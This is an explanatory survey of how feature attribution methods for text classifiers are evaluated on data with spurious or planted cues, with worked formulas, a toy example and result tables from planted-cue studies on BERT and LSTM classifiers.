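# Evaluating explanation methods for text classifiers on data with spurious or deceptive cues

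## Misleading cues in text data and the explanations meant to reveal them

A text classifier sorts writing into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless comments. It learns from labeled examples, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up applying. Explanation methods are procedures for recovering part of that rule, most often by marking the words that mattered most to a single prediction. Developers need these methods above all to find out when a classifier relies on something that has little to do with the task, and researchers evaluate the methods by checking whether they reveal such cases.

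### Star ratings in film reviews

Researchers have long used a collection of 50,000 reviews from the film website IMDB to train and test sentiment classifiers. The labels come from the reviewers' own scores. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a review with 7 or more points out of 10 counts as positive, one with 4 or fewer counts as negative, and reviews in between are left out. Many reviewers also type their score into the text, so a classifier can correctly label a review that ends with "3 out of 10" from that phrase alone. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) found such expressions in at least 12 percent of the reviews, about equally often under both labels.

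The most direct evidence that classifiers use the score comes from Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They trained RoBERTa-large to 95.9 percent accuracy on IMDB, then had a second model edit reviews, changing as little as possible, until the prediction flipped. One review praises the depth of the characters and the acting, and ends with "7/10". Changing that to "4/10" made the prediction negative. To see whether this was a pattern, they took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which an edit of at most 5 percent of the review's length had flipped the prediction, and looked for tokens that the edits removed or inserted more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. "4/10" ranked first among removals that turned a negative prediction positive, and "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were the top three among removals that turned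 a positive prediction negative.

Ross and colleagues conclude that when a score is present the classifier "may ignore the content of the review". Later accounts make stronger claims. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, write that sentiment classifiers built on BERT, the model from which RoBERTa descends, learn to largely ignore the text once a score appears in it. In a blog post with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) add that "7 out of 10" triggers a positive prediction even after someone rewrites the rest of the review to be negative. The published counts support only the weaker claim that the score can decide a prediction. They come from reviews selected because a tiny edit was enough to change the prediction, so they don't show how often this happens.

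Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had called negative, scored every token for its importance to the prediction, and sorted the reviews into five groups by their top-scoring tokens. In one group, the most important tokens in almost every review were digits and slashes, and 98 percent of the reviews contained a typed score. But only half of the 245 reviews with a typed score were in this group. In most of the other reviews with a typed score, the importance method put at most one digit among the top five tokens. BERT may have classified those reviews by other words, or it may have used the typed score and the method missed it. The importance scores alone cannot show which, and every explanation has this problem when nobody knows the classifier's rule.

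### Spurious cues, planted cues and deceptive text

A cue is any feature of a text that a classifier could use to predict the label, such as a word, phrase, pattern or topic. A cue is spurious when it is correlated with the label in the training data for some reason other than what the task is meant to measure. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning does not make this distinction, because it treats any feature that predicts the label as a good one. They instead define spurious association causally, as when a common cause produces two things and neither affects the other. A practical test is to imagine changing the feature and ask whether the label would still apply.

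The typed score is an awkward case for this test. The reviewer's opinion produces both the score in the text and the star rating that became the label. If someone changed "3 stars" to "8 stars" in an otherwise damning review, most readers would presumably still call it damning, so by this test the score is spurious. Yet when Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to turn negative reviews into positive ones without needless changes, altering the score was among the eight common kinds of edit they found. The workers evidently considered the score part of the verdict. Whether a classifier should use the score depends on its purpose. Using it helps someone who only wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film, but it is a problem for someone who wants a classifier that can judge prose, including prose with no score in it. An explanation method can at most show that the classifier uses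 the score.

Negation words in natural language inference are a cleaner example. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, for which crowd workers had written one hypothesis of each kind per premise. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradicting hypothesis was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and many workers used it. Such habits made the labels so predictable that a simple classifier that never saw the premise correctly labeled 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI. Always guessing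 the most common label gets about 35 percent.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger systems that saw the premise. These scored 92 to 93 percent on the SNLI pairs that the premise-blind classifier had got right, and 69 to 73 percent on the rest. The gap suggests that the systems rely heavily on the same cues, although the remaining pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to those cues.

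A shortcut is a decision rule, based on a spurious cue, that a model has actually learned. A cue can be present in the data without the model learning a shortcut from it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for shortcuts by having a language model edit MultiNLI pairs to remove a cue while preserving the correct label, then measuring how much the classifier's prediction changed. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 percentage points on average, and the cue passed their test for a shortcut in both BERT and RoBERTa. Three other patterns associated with contradiction in the data, including a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise combined with "no" in the hypothesis, changed BERT's predictions but barely changed RoBERTa's. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so inferring shortcuts from word counts in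 the training data would have given the wrong answer for one of them.

Identity words similarly mislead classifiers in toxicity detection. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to imbalances in the training data. Ebert and colleagues found the same problem in a BERT classifier, which gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a .85 probability of being toxic. The models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested still had the problem. In a collection of online comments, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by nearly 50 percentage points. That number is an upper bound on the effect of those terms, since the edits often removed several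 cues at once.

Some cues correlate strongly with the label but are not shortcuts. In IMDB reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found families of words, such as "superb" and "stupid", that correlated strongly with the label, as expected of words that express sentiment. Editing them out while preserving the review's overall sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than one point, so none counted as a shortcut. They did not test the typed scores there, so the null result does not apply to those scores.

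In every case so far, the researchers had to infer what the classifier relied on. A planted cue is a spurious cue that experimenters add to the data so that they know what the model should rely on. Filippova and Ebert describe a pair of invented tokens, "zeroa" and "onea", whose order sets the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes first, despite the positive wording.

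Deceptive text is written to mislead the reader, such as a glowing hotel review by someone who never stayed at the hotel, and it need not contain any spurious cue. If people who invent a visit really do write more vaguely about the room, then vagueness is a legitimate sign of invention, and a classifier that detects fabricated reviews should use it. The same classifier can still rely on a spurious cue. If all the fabricated reviews in its training data were about hotels in one city and all the genuine ones were about hotels elsewhere, the city's name would predict the label perfectly but have nothing to do with lying.

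### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have one property without the other. They give the example of a system with an extra component trained on human-written justifications to write one for each decision. Its text will read well, but nothing ties it to the process that produced the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences, and in a second essay, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

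The distinction matters most for explanations that highlight words. Suppose a negative review contains both "terrible" and "3/10". Highlighting "terrible" looks right, while highlighting "3", "/" and "10" looks like a malfunction. A developer who judges methods by how their highlights look will prefer the method that marks "terrible". If the classifier actually relied on the score, that developer has discarded the only useful finding. Debugging is meant to reveal where the model departs from what a sensible reader would do, so the most valuable highlight will often be one that such a reader finds odd. But a method that marks words at random also produces odd highlights, so an odd highlight is worth following up only to the extent that the method is faithful.

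Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's decision process in a form that allows direct comparison. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. Bastings and colleagues list several, including agreement with the words people consider important, the change in predicted probability after deleting the marked words, and agreement with a simpler model. These measures have led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the matter as open, since different measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

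Explanation methods can also contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues used four common methods to compute importance scores for one BERT classifier on a short review containing the name "eastwood". One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, another gave it the lowest, and a third put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier's predictions depended on who is in a film could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

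### How the methods compute their scores

These are all feature attribution methods, also called input salience methods, which give each token (a word or piece of a word) a number for its importance to the prediction. A classifier turns each of the $n$ tokens in a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes an output $f$, here the score for one class, from the embeddings $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f$ lists the rates at which $f$ changes with respect to each number in the embedding of token $i$.

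The gradient norm takes the length of that list as the importance of the token:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f \rVert_2$$

The method measures sensitivity. Its score is a length, which is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it. Some researchers have considered the method unsuitable for that reason.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, number by number, and adds up the products:

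$$s_i = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

The result is signed and estimates how much $f$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming $f$ kept changing at its current rate. That assumption is usually false for a neural network. A well-trained model's confidence may already be so high that a small change to any token has almost no effect, which is called saturation. The gradient is then close to zero even for the token that determined the prediction.

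Integrated gradients are a remedy for saturation. The user picks a baseline $\mathbf{b}$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the method averages the gradient at $m$ points along the straight line from the baseline to the actual text:

$$s_i = (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{b}_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f\!\left(\mathbf{b} + \tfrac{j}{m}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\right)$$

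As $m$ grows, the sum of the scores approaches $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{b})$, so the method divides the whole difference between text and baseline among the tokens. The baseline is hard to choose for text. A black picture may work for images, but no text is as obviously empty of information. Practitioners use embeddings of all zeros, or the embedding of the special token that marks a masked, unknown or padding position, and each choice defines "absent" differently.

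LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text, masks or deletes a random subset of tokens in each, and records the classifier's output on every copy. Write $z_i = 1$ if token $i$ survives in a copy and $z_i = 0$ if it does not. LIME then fits a linear formula to the outputs,

$$\min_{w_0, \dots, w_n} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i \Big)^2$$

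and uses the fitted weight $w_i$ as the importance of token $i$. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes copies that resemble the original count for more. The user decides how steeply it falls off, how many copies to make (Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000), and what goes in the place of a missing token.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all tokens. The importance of token $i$ is

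$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \,\big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The score for token $i$ is the change in the model's output when that token is added, averaged over all orders in which the tokens can be added one at a time to an empty text. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. Calculating them exactly requires the output for every subset of tokens, and a 20-token sentence has over a million subsets. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods for estimating the scores with less computation, and one popular version uses a weighted linear fit much like LIME's.

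Attention weights are numbers that BERT and its relatives compute in any case. At each layer the model updates the representation of token $i$ by mixing in information from every token $j$, in the proportions

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{r})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_l / \sqrt{r})}$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are vectors of length $r$ that the model derives from the two tokens. To use attention as an explanation, one typically reads off the weights at the position from which the model makes its prediction, often averaged over layers. They are positive and add up to 1. They measure how much of a token goes into the mixture, which is a different thing from its effect on the output, since later layers may discard what earlier ones mixed in.

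Training-data attribution identifies the training examples that most influenced a prediction, typically by estimating how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without a given example. It can in principle expose a cue that no single word carries, such as overlap between two sentences, if the identified examples share that cue.

### A worked example

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes it plain how far these definitions come apart. Let $d$, $c$ and $k$ each be 1 if a certain token is in the review and 0 if it is not. The first marks the word "dull". The other two are cue tokens that count only together, much as an "8" is no sign of a good review until "out of 10" comes after it. The classifier is

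$$f = -1.5d + 4ck$$

and it calls a review positive when $f$ is above zero. A review with all three tokens gets $f = -1.5 + 4 = 2.5$ and counts as positive. It does so because of the cue, since without the pair $f$ would be $-1.5$.

The gradient of $f$ is $-1.5$ for $d$, $4k$ for $c$ and $4c$ for $k$. With all three tokens present, these values are $-1.5$, 4 and 4, and gradient times input gives the same numbers because each input equals 1. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a baseline of zeros, on which $c$ and $k$ both equal some $t$ between 0 and 1. The gradient for $c$ is $4t$ on this path, so its average is 2. (With 100 steps the formula above gives 2.02.) The Shapley value averages a token's contribution over all orders in which the tokens can be added. Adding $c$ contributes 4 if $k$ is already present and nothing otherwise, so the average is 2.

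The weights LIME assigns depend on its settings. If the weighting of the copies amounts to keeping each token with probability $p$, the best linear fit gives $c$ and $k$ a weight of $4p$ each. This weight is 2 if all eight possible versions of the review count equally, and close to 4 if only near-complete copies count. The toy classifier has no attention weights to inspect.

| Method | "dull" | $c$ | $k$ | Sum |
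|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Gradient times input | −1.5 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley values | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| LIME | −1.5 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Fall in $f$ when one removes the token alone | −1.5 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Removing either cue token alone lowers $f$ by 4, which is the score gradient times input gives each token. Removing both also lowers $f$ by 4, so adding the two scores counts the pair's effect twice. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this by splitting the 4 between the tokens, but the resulting score of 2 is a token's share of the total, not the effect of removing one or both. The two kinds of score agree only when each token's effect on $f$ does not depend on the other tokens.

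The difference can change which word ranks first. If "dull" has a weight of $-3$ instead of $-1.5$, the review still counts as positive, with $f = 1$, and still only because of the cue. Ranked by absolute size, gradient times input puts the cue tokens first, at 4 each against 3 for "dull". Integrated gradients and Shapley values put "dull" first, at 3 against 2 for each cue token. A developer who looked only at the top-ranked word would find the cue with gradient times input but miss it with the other two methods. Ranking by support for the predicted class would put the cue tokens first with all three methods.

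The choice of baseline for integrated gradients has a similar effect. If the baseline has $k = 1$ and $d = c = 0$, then $k$ never varies along the path, so $c$ receives the full 4, $k$ receives nothing, and the explanation omits half of the cue.

All of these scores also fail to show interactions between features. The formula $-1.5d + 2c + 2k$, in which each cue token works independently, gets the same integrated gradients and Shapley values as the original. But removing $c$ turns the original classifier's output negative, while the formula's output stays positive at 0.5. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge this limit of salience scores.

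With three features and a known formula, anyone can trace each disagreement to how the methods define importance. That isn't possible for "eastwood", where the methods may have differed because they define importance differently, because one used a poor baseline, or because one did not reflect what the model was doing. To tell which, one would have to know beforehand whether the classifier used the name.

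## How planting a cue gives explanations a known right answer

In ordinary data, nobody knows which cues a classifier uses, so nobody can check whether an explanation is right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that this follows from the methods' purpose, which is to find spurious cues that developers don't know about. A developer who suspected a cue could compare predictions on texts with and without it, and would hardly need an explanation.

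Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as comparing an explanation with the words people consider important. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, this comparison assumes that an accurate model makes its predictions for the reasons people expect. A classifier that relies on a shortcut violates that assumption, so a faithful explanation method can score poorly for correctly identifying the shortcut.

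Another measure is how much deleting the marked words changes the prediction. Zhou and colleagues show how this can fail when either of two features is enough. Suppose a classifier calls a comment toxic if it contains at least one of two insults, and a comment contains both. Deleting one insult changes nothing, so that insult wrongly appears irrelevant. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, point out that texts with words missing are unlike anything in the training data, so a large change in the output may only mean that the model handles such texts badly. Retraining the classifier without the marked words avoids this problem, but the new model may reach the same accuracy with some other feature, which would make it seem that the old model had not used the marked words even if it had.

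### Why a cue in the data is not enough

Experimenters plant a cue by changing the training data so that the cue predicts the label. They then train a classifier and check whether an explanation points to the cue. If the classifier uses the cue, they know what a correct explanation should point to.

That condition is easy to overlook because "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates these meanings. Experimenters who plant a cue control which features determine the label, but a test of faithfulness needs the features that influence the prediction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection to evaluations that assign each input one correct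 explanation regardless of which model made the prediction.

Even a model that makes no mistakes may not use all the features that its data was designed to make relevant. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on synthetic pictures whose labels depended on objects at both the center and the edge. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that ignored the center would have been faithful, but it would have scored worse on a test based on the data's design. Zhou and colleagues found a similar fault in an existing dataset in which all the dogs had one background and all the birds another. Its creators held that a correct explanation should point only to the background, but a classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same pictures could also reach high accuracy from the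 animals alone.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so they know what the network uses. But developers want to explain trained models, and a method may behave differently on those. Zhou and colleagues instead train a model on data with altered labels. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a cue that matches the new label. A two-class classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a classifier with clearly higher accuracy on a large test set must be using the cue.

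With $r = 0.5$, the original content no longer predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues did this with beer reviews, assigning random labels and then changing every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A network trained on these reviews was more than 97 percent accurate, which was possible only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the network's attention weight, so attention would have given a developer almost no hint that the network relied on them.

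This setup makes the right answer certain, but it leaves the classifier nothing to learn about beer. Real classifiers with shortcuts usually do their main task fairly well and also use the spurious cue. It takes more work to plant a cue in such a classifier and still be sure of the right answer.

### Data Staining: new labels on unchanged texts

Sippy and colleagues keep the texts unchanged and relabel part of the data by a simple rule, which they call a stain. In their illustration, the rule labels every review about cotton candy positive. A classifier trained on the stained data should call "This cotton candy ruined my day" positive, and a faithful explanation should point to the words "cotton candy".

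The experiments used two words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Every training review containing those words received the label that had been less common among such reviews. The data were film reviews from IMDB, cell phone reviews from Amazon and book reviews from Goodreads. Five kinds of classifier that ignore word order were trained on them: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and a simple neural network.

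Before testing any explanation, they checked on held-out reviews that the classifier had learned the rule. They required it to agree with the rule on at least 90 percent of reviews containing the two words, and the average was 95 percent. They then explained only reviews whose label the rule had changed. If the rule changed a review's label from negative to positive, the rest of the wording is mostly evidence against the new label, so the two words are the most likely reason for the prediction. They scored each explanation by the share of the two words that appeared among its top-ranked words, using a cutoff of one to five words.

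Logistic regression and decision trees served as a check on the procedure because their word importances can be read directly from the model. These importances scored perfectly in every run, so at least these models had learned the intended rule.

Sippy and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and a "greedy" explainer, which looks for the words whose removal changes the classifier's output most. The greedy explainer was best or among the best in most combinations of dataset and classifier, but did consistently worse than the others on decision trees. SHAP did poorly on gradient-boosted trees, and the methods did not differ significantly on logistic regression. The experiment was fairly small, with five runs per combination and 50 explained reviews per run.

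Sippy and colleagues were surprised that the greedy explainer succeeded, because it ignores interactions between words and their rule depends on such an interaction. Its success is less surprising if it removes each word separately from the full review, because both words of a pair then get a high score, as in the last row of the table for the toy classifier above. If either word had been enough to trigger the rule, removing only one would have changed nothing. The greedy explainer's lead may therefore depend on the kind of rule they chose.

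The planted words are ordinary words, so other words may also stand in for them. If "cotton" and "candy" always occur together and the rule mentions only "cotton", a classifier can follow the rule perfectly by looking for "candy". An explanation that names "candy" would then be faithful but still lose points. Sippy and colleagues therefore repeat the experiment with different random words and use the scores only to compare methods. They calculate that if two explainers each have an even chance of naming the stand-in, the chance that this scoring error counts against the same explainer in all $n$ runs is $1/4^n$.

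With five runs, the chance that an explainer loses every run is about one in a thousand. But under the same assumptions, the chance that a given explainer is behind on average after five runs is about 38 percent. Averaging also can't help if the error mostly affects one explainer. When the classifier uses the stand-in, the faithful explainer loses points. How much this matters depends on how often good stand-ins exist. The strongest correlation between any two words in the three datasets was 0.62, so the classifiers had no perfect stand-ins.

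Bastings and colleagues rightly criticize the method for giving no strong guarantee that the planted words are the model's most important evidence. They also say it covers only single-word cues, but the published experiments used two words because one-word rules had not produced significant differences between the explainers.

### Decoys that a model will learn and a person won't notice

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed a shared collection of classifiers with planted faults, so that researchers could test explanation methods on the same cases. They call a planted cue a decoy, and most of their paper is about what makes a good decoy.

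They describe a decoy $d$ in a dataset $X$ by three quantities. Its applicability $a_d$ is the number of texts that contain it, and its coverage is that number as a share of the dataset, $c_d = a_d / |X|$. Its productivity is the share of the texts containing it that have the most common label among them:

$$p_d = \frac{\max_{c} \, \big|\{\text{texts that contain } d \text{ and have label } c\}\big|}{a_d}$$

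If 40 of 1,000 reviews contain a word and 36 of those are positive, the word has an applicability of 40, a coverage of 0.04 and a productivity of 0.9.

A decoy should be adoptable, meaning that a model will learn it. It must be either simpler than the legitimate ways of solving the task or a much better predictor, and it must cover enough examples for the model to generalize from it. The model must also be able to represent it. For example, a classifier that ignores word order can't learn a cue based on a word's position. A decoy should also be natural, so that the altered texts still look like ordinary texts. This is partly so that the results carry over to real faults, and partly because people wouldn't need the explanation if they could notice the decoy by reading the data.

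A planted cue should be easy for a model to learn but hard for a person to notice, and these requirements can conflict. In one existing dataset, positive film reviews contain the extra word "text" at a random position and negative ones the extra word "video", which produces sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". A model learns this easily, but a person reading a few examples will see that something is wrong. Idahl and colleagues made a more natural decoy by deleting every negative review that contained "movie". The remaining reviews are intact, and every one that contains "movie" is positive, which gives the word a productivity of 1. On test reviews containing the word, a BERT classifier trained on this data was right only 47.5 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though the decoy affected less than 3.3 percent of reviews.

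The drop in accuracy shows that the decoy misled the classifier, but it doesn't determine the right explanation for every review. Sippy and colleagues give the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A classifier could call this positive because of the adjectives, because of "movie", or because of both, so an explanation that ranks "gorgeous" above "movie" might be correct. They reduce this ambiguity by explaining only reviews whose label contradicts the original one.

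Idahl and colleagues also ask that a benchmark measure how quickly people find a fault. Many studies show participants only texts that contain the cue, which assumes that somebody has already found those texts. With a coverage of 3.3 percent, a developer who picks reviews at random has to read about 30 explanations on average to reach one that could reveal the problem, and has a 19 percent chance of finding none in the first 50.

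### The protocol of Bastings and colleagues

Bastings and colleagues wanted a classifier that still does its original task and a cue that leaves little doubt about the right answer. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of cue and decide how it will appear in the text.
2. Add synthetic examples containing the cue to a real dataset, and make a separate test set in which every example contains it.
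3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and confirm that they do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Verify that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the cue.
5. Score the tokens with every explanation method under test.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the cue tokens.

They tested three types of cue, all made of invented tokens that never occur in the original data. They note that a real word would also work if the data contained no counterexamples to the rule.

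The simplest cue is a single token, where #0 anywhere in a text makes the label 0 and #1 makes it 1. A model may similarly treat a negation word as a sign of contradiction. In the token-in-context cue, #0 or #1 sets the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair cue, #0 and #1 both appear and whichever comes first sets the label, as with "zeroa" and "onea" in the earlier example. These last two cues imitate the typed scores in film reviews, where several tokens have to appear together and in the right order.

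To make a synthetic example for the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues take a random text from the original dataset, choose the order of the two tokens at random, insert them at random positions, and set the label according to the order. The two tokens of a cue are never more than 50 tokens apart. They add these examples to the original dataset, making it 20 percent larger. They chose this figure without tuning it, so that the model would see the cue often enough to learn it and would still learn the original task.

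For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts and left the label unchanged. For example, "A charming and zeroa fun movie" remains positive. Otherwise, a strange token would always mark a synthetic example, and the model might treat such examples differently from ordinary ones.

They applied the protocol to BERT and to an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The data came from IMDB, the shorter film reviews in SST2, and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. Averaged over the three cue types, adding the cue lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points. Idahl and colleagues, by contrast, expect a successful decoy to lower accuracy on the original data substantially. The difference arises because "movie" occurs in ordinary reviews and misleads the model there, while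 #0 does not occur in them.

### Two checks that the model uses the cue

For the first check, the model trained on the mixed data must reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on the fully synthetic test set. This rules out a model that failed to learn the cue or applies it inconsistently. The labels in this test set depend on the inserted tokens, not on what the review says, so a model that relied on sentiment would get about half right. BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7 percent for every combination of dataset and cue, and the LSTM's was at least 99.8 percent.

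The second check uses the model trained on the original data, which does not contain the cue. This model should do no better than chance on the same test set, and it scored 50 percent every time. This rules out that the rest of the text predicts the label. If a programming error had left the original sentiment labels in place, a model could reach high accuracy on the synthetic test set without using the cue, and the first check would not reveal the mistake. The second check would, because a BERT classifier that labels about 93 percent of ordinary reviews correctly would score far above 50 percent.

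Together the checks are strong evidence that the cue decides the predictions, but weaker evidence that the model needs both tokens of a two-token cue. In the test set for the token in context, every example contains the context token, so a model that ignored it and used only #0 or #1 would also score 100 percent. The ordinary reviews with a lone token discourage this during training, since such a model would mislabel many of them, but neither check tests for it. If a model ignored the context token, an explanation that left it out would be faithful but would still lose points.

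### Precision and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues score each method's ranking in two ways. Let $k$ be the number of tokens in the cue, $G(x)$ the set of cue tokens in text $x$, and $T_r(x)$ the $r$ tokens that the method ranks highest. Precision@k is the share of the top $k$ places that cue tokens occupy, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

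Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to cover every cue token:

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \min \{\, r : G(x) \subseteq T_r(x) \,\}$$

This formula follows the paper's verbal definition because the printed formula appears to swap the two sets. Higher precision and lower mean rank are better. The best possible mean rank is $k$.

Suppose the cue has two tokens and a method explains three reviews:

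| Review | Ranks of the cue tokens | Cue tokens in the top 2 | Precision | Rank needed to cover both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 13 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 |
| C | 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 6.7 |

Precision and mean rank detect different failures. If the second cue token in review B came 200th instead of 13th, precision would still be 0.5, but the mean rank would rise from 6.7 to 69. A developer reading that explanation would see half of the cue and probably never reach the rest. In review C, both tokens are close enough to the top that a patient reader would find them, yet the method's precision is 0.

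The methods' different definitions of importance also affect these scores. For example, a classifier might add 3 to its output for "gorgeous" and, for a pair of cue tokens, add 4 in one order and subtract 4 in the other. The cue always decides the label, because $3 + 4$ is positive and $3 - 4$ is negative, so this classifier would have perfect accuracy on the synthetic reviews. When the cue is positive, gradient times input gives each cue token 4 and ranks both above "gorgeous", for a precision of 1. Shapley values split the 4 between the two tokens, so "gorgeous" ranks first with 3 and precision falls to 0.5.

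This can happen only when the rest of the review agrees with the cue. If the cue is negative, "gorgeous" counts against the prediction, and both methods put the cue tokens first when ranking by support for the predicted class. Bastings and colleagues also ran their tests on synthetic reviews in which the cue always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. Agreement between cue and wording therefore does not explain the large differences they found between methods.

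## The view that a well-chosen attribution method finds the cue

Based on their tests, Bastings and colleagues think feature attribution can reveal a word-level shortcut if the developer uses a method that has already ranked planted cues correctly for the same kind of model and cue. Their most concrete advice is to use the gradient norm, the simplest method they compared, when a developer suspects that a simple combination of tokens decides a BERT classifier's label.

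Proponents of this view deliberately restrict the claim to words. An attribution method produces one number per token, which suits a cue made of tokens. If the cue were a grammatical pattern at a certain place in the sentence, readers would probably not guess it even from perfectly faithful highlights on a dozen texts. Proponents also think word-level cues, such as negation words and identity terms, are probably the most important problem that highlights could help with. For cues based on syntax or on overlap between two sentences, Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a planted cue of that kind.

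### Scores for BERT and the LSTM

Each combination of dataset and cue type had its own BERT classifier and its own LSTM, nine of each. The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that are cue tokens. Each cell lists the scores for SST2, IMDB and Toxicity in that order. A random ranking scores 0.10 at best.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
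| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient average | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
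| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
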